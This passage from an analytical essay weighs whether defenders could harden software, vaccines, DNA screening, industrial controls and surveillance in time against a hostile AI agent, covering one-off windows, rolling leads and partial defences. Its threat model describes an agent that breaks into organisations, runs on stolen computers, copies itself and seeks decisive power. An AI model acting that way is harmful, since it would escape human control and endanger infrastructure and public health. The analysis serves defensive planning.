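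Repairs also don't continue at a constant rate, because some owners never update their machines and some old programs no longer have maintainers. If 5% of machines never receive a repair, no window is long enough for repairs alone to bring the unrepaired share down to 1%, and people have to replace or disconnect those machines. But defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first, which makes the remaining 28% less harmful than a random 28% would be.

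### Build times outside software

Drexler's plan covers physical threats as well as software, and vaccines have the best-documented timetable of any physical defence. Devex's *CEPI's 100-day mission to develop a new vaccine* reports that a COVID-19 vaccine received emergency authorisation 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was released. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to reduce this to 100 days. A window of 5.5 months, or about 167 days, would be long enough to meet that target but only about half as long as the COVID-19 vaccine took.

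In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas". An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Ebola virus, tested it later that year. According to CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), two vaccines designed for the virus were in early safety trials 100 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. On November 30, day 197, the first participants received one of them in a trial of whether it prevents the disease. By then, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The vaccine's manufacturer had already made about 620,000 doses, but no regulator had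 approved it because nobody yet knew whether it worked.

Designing a vaccine takes very little of this time. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, so even instant design would have saved less than 1% of the 326 days. This is another case of Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to explain why companies want to remove people from automated work. Manufacturing can also be quick. Once the Serum Institute of India had the materials, it made Bundibugyo doses for trials in two weeks. But the first safety trials began only after 12 or 13 weeks. Laboratories had survivors' blood samples and the chemicals for testing them, but lost time negotiating agreements and arranging transport to move the samples across borders.

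AI could shorten some of these stages. The Secretariat's report describes language models already improving vaccine design and outbreak detection. Better predictions could also spare developers from testing candidates that will fail. But a trial of whether a vaccine prevents a disease needs volunteers who may be exposed to it, and enough time for some unprotected volunteers to fall ill. Regulators then have to review the results. The work also needs funding, and governments including those of the United States, Britain, Germany and France cut their funding for international health and research in 2025.

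In *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, Bennett and Embry (2025) recommend doing as much of the slow work as possible before an outbreak. They want researchers to take vaccines for related viruses through early trials, manufacturers to keep factories ready, and regulators to agree on how to assess a familiar vaccine technology that targets a new virus. More than a decade of work on viruses related to Bundibugyo still left gaps, so this preparation takes years.

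Vaccines are also hard to fit into the window calculation. The 100-day clock starts only after scientists have detected and identified a threat, as CEPI's director of strategy points out in Lucera (2026), *From pandemic to preparedness*. Defenders can use the window to build factories, trial networks and agreements that would speed up a response, but they can't finish a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen yet, so people would still be exposed while each new vaccine was in development. Toner recommends stockpiling protective equipment, which doesn't require knowing the virus. The pace would depend mostly on factories and budgets.

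Toner also recommends better screening of synthetic DNA, with rules like those in President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is requesting part of a dangerous organism. AI could help improve the checking software, and a willing company could presumably install it within weeks. But a buyer refused by one company can try another, so the build time ends only when every supplier that could fill a dangerous order uses the software. That requires laws in many countries and inspectors to enforce them. Toner doesn't estimate how long this would take, but international rules seem much more likely to take years than months.

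Industrial control equipment, which runs machinery such as pumps and turbines, is slow to replace for physical reasons. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) repeats Anthropic's warning that securing critical infrastructure may take years. Chmura also expects restricted access to Mythos to give well-resourced defenders only a temporary advantage. Suppose a utility replaces its controllers at a steady rate over 15 years. It would replace about 3% of them in 5.5 months, and an emergency programme five times as fast would still need three years to replace them all.

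AI could list a utility's vulnerable equipment, design replacements and test them in simulation. The utility would still have to buy the hardware, train installers and shut down machinery during the installation. It can protect itself sooner by disconnecting controllers from outside networks or putting a filtering device in front of them. These measures leave the old flaws in place, so an intruder who finds another way to reach the equipment could still exploit them.

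The surveillance and physical security in Drexler's plan would probably take the longest. The nearest precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says this effort has required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970. Nuclear inspectors also had an advantage that Drexler's would lack, because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to produce.

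Drexler's inspectors would have to watch far more than one scarce material. Toner compares AI to a hypothetical in which advances in technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. Inspectors would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI has a similar problem because the computing needed for any given ability keeps getting cheaper.

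AI could make such a system easier to run by examining sensor data, looking for breaches and designing less intrusive inspections. It might also help governments find terms they could all accept. But each government would still have to decide whether to let others inspect its territory, and a powerful country could refuse. Drexler's later hope that a crisis would make leaders act quickly is plausible for a country's own defences, but less so for worldwide surveillance, because a crisis can also make governments trust each other less. If this part of the plan took even ten years, the build time would be more than 20 times the window in the worked example.

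### One window or a rolling lead

So far the calculation has assumed a single window, in which defenders complete their defence once and it doesn't matter if everyone else catches up afterwards. Defenders could instead have a rolling lead, staying *L* months ahead of attackers at every level of capability. Defenders can use each stronger model to find a new class of flaws, and attackers can find the same flaws *L* months later. If repairs take *B* months, each new class is exposed for *B* − *L* months, or not at all if *B* is less than *L*.

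Suppose defenders always get a new capability 5.5 months before attackers. If everyone can repair a class of flaws in three months, the repairs are finished before attackers have the capability. If getting almost everyone to install the repairs takes 20 months, attackers can exploit each class for 14.5 months. With a new class every four months, they would have three or four to exploit at any time.

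Firefox offers the best case for a single window. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April after Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in the browser, concludes that the number of flaws is limited and that defenders are gaining the means to find them all. Security has long favoured attackers partly because a skilled person could spend months finding one flaw that automated tools had missed. If machines can easily find everything such a person could, attackers lose that advantage. Mozilla also reported that the model found no flaw that the best human researchers couldn't have found. Mozilla didn't expect future models to uncover entirely new kinds of flaw, because people had built Firefox in parts they could understand.

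Seven months later, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported that another model, GPT-6 Cyber, had helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) adds that OpenAI suggested fixes and that Mozilla had begun sending out updates. April's search therefore hadn't found everything, but Mozilla could still be right that the supply is limited. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws, and Mythos Preview then found 271. The fall to 81 might mean that few flaws remain, or only that OpenAI searched less of the code.

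One way to estimate how many flaws a version of Firefox contains would be to have two models search it independently. If each found 100 flaws and 50 were the same, the total would be roughly 200. The estimate would be too low if both models tended to miss the same kinds of flaw.

Even if the browser has a limited number of flaws, programmers keep adding new ones as they change it. If they add 20 a month and fix half of the open ones every three months, the number open settles at about 87. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws might then multiply faster than anyone could find them.

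Firefox's developers now work much as one would expect with a rolling lead. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) point out in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that such counts are an imperfect guide to security, because software makers don't have to list every flaw they find themselves. But the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that security repairs take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, was fairly optimistic that AI was helping his engineers repair flaws before attackers could use them.

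Mozilla has also shortened its build time by releasing new versions of Firefox more often since September. It has skilled engineers, free access to leading models and a program that updates itself, which makes it one of the defenders most likely to sustain a rolling lead. Ament and colleagues still managed to attack six recent versions of the browser with an open model by using fixes that hadn't reached users. They didn't need a model that could find the flaws unaided, because each fix gave them a new starting point. The lead that mattered was therefore the few days before users received the update.

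Drexler's strongest conclusion depends on a single window. He hopes for physical security regardless of what a hostile agent wants, and only a nearly complete search for possible attacks could justify that hope. Surveillance and security work would continue after the window closed, but mostly to apply defences that people had already designed.

With a rolling lead, opponents always have the previous model while defenders repair the flaws that the newest one has revealed. Opponents can attack the defenders' computers, copy the newest model or disrupt the repairs, any of which would shorten the lead. Defenders also have to keep funding the work and can never fall behind. Toner thinks that using the newest models to defend against older ones can work to some extent in some cases, but treats it as only one part of a strategy.

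A rolling lead could still support a weaker version of Drexler's claim. Defenders who stay a few months ahead and have far more computing power could keep an agent from gaining one of Bostrom's superpowers, even if they never completed their defence. The agent might still do serious damage.

Formal verification could turn a rolling lead into a single window for small, stable programs, because a stronger model can't find a flaw that a proof rules out. Defenders have to maintain the proof when they change the program, but they don't have to search for flaws again whenever a better model comes out. For a whole browser or operating system, a rolling lead seems the most anyone can expect soon.

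### Whether a partial defence is enough

Requiring a defence to be finished may seem too strict, since few people expect any defence to be perfect. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. By that standard, defenders in the worked example do well by repairing 72% of the flaws before the window closes, because some attackers will fail, others will need more time, and criminals with small budgets may give up.

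Firefox shows how incomplete defences can together stop attacks that any one of them would let through. The browser runs the content of each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that can't freely use the rest of the computer. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an attacker would have to combine a flaw in the sandbox with another flaw to take over the whole browser. Willison found it reassuring that existing layers of protection had blocked many of the AI's attempts.

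The usual objection is that defenders must protect everything while attackers need to succeed only once. Withers (2025) adds in *Tipping the Scales* that AI could make this imbalance worse. If the best models become expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford to check everything they own, while an attacker can concentrate on one promising part. Defenders who use the same software can share some of the cost. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel for flaws, and everyone who uses Linux can benefit from the repairs, but a hospital that wrote its own records program would have to pay the full cost of checking it.

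A simple model shows when partial repair helps. Suppose an organisation starts with ten flaws, any one of which would let an agent in, and the agent tries them all. If each flaw has a 28% chance of still being open, independently of the others, the agent gets in 96% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it gets in about 10% of the time. Now suppose the agent must get through two independent layers, each with ten such flaws. It still succeeds 93% of the time at 28%, but less than 1% of the time at 1%. A second layer helps much more once defenders have repaired nearly every flaw.

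The model is pessimistic because it assumes an agent that has unlimited patience and is never detected. For real attackers, each attempt uses resources and may alert somebody. Against attackers like those of autumn 2026, who mostly exploited familiar mistakes, every repair helps, and a defence that is 72% complete is much better than none. The numbers are more accurate for an agent that can run for months on stolen computers, copy itself and learn from each failure.

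Getting into one organisation is also far from taking over the world. An agent on a bakery's server has gained some computing power, but it may have left traces that help defenders remove it and protect other machines. Partial defences can slow its spread and give people more time to respond. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage the agent can do first and whether people can reverse it. A company can usually restore stolen or deleted files from backups and replace its passwords. If the open route leads to a power grid, the damage may last for months, and if it leads to the release of a dangerous virus, closing the route afterwards cannot undo the release. The threats for which a partial defence is least adequate are therefore largely the ones for which the build times are longest.
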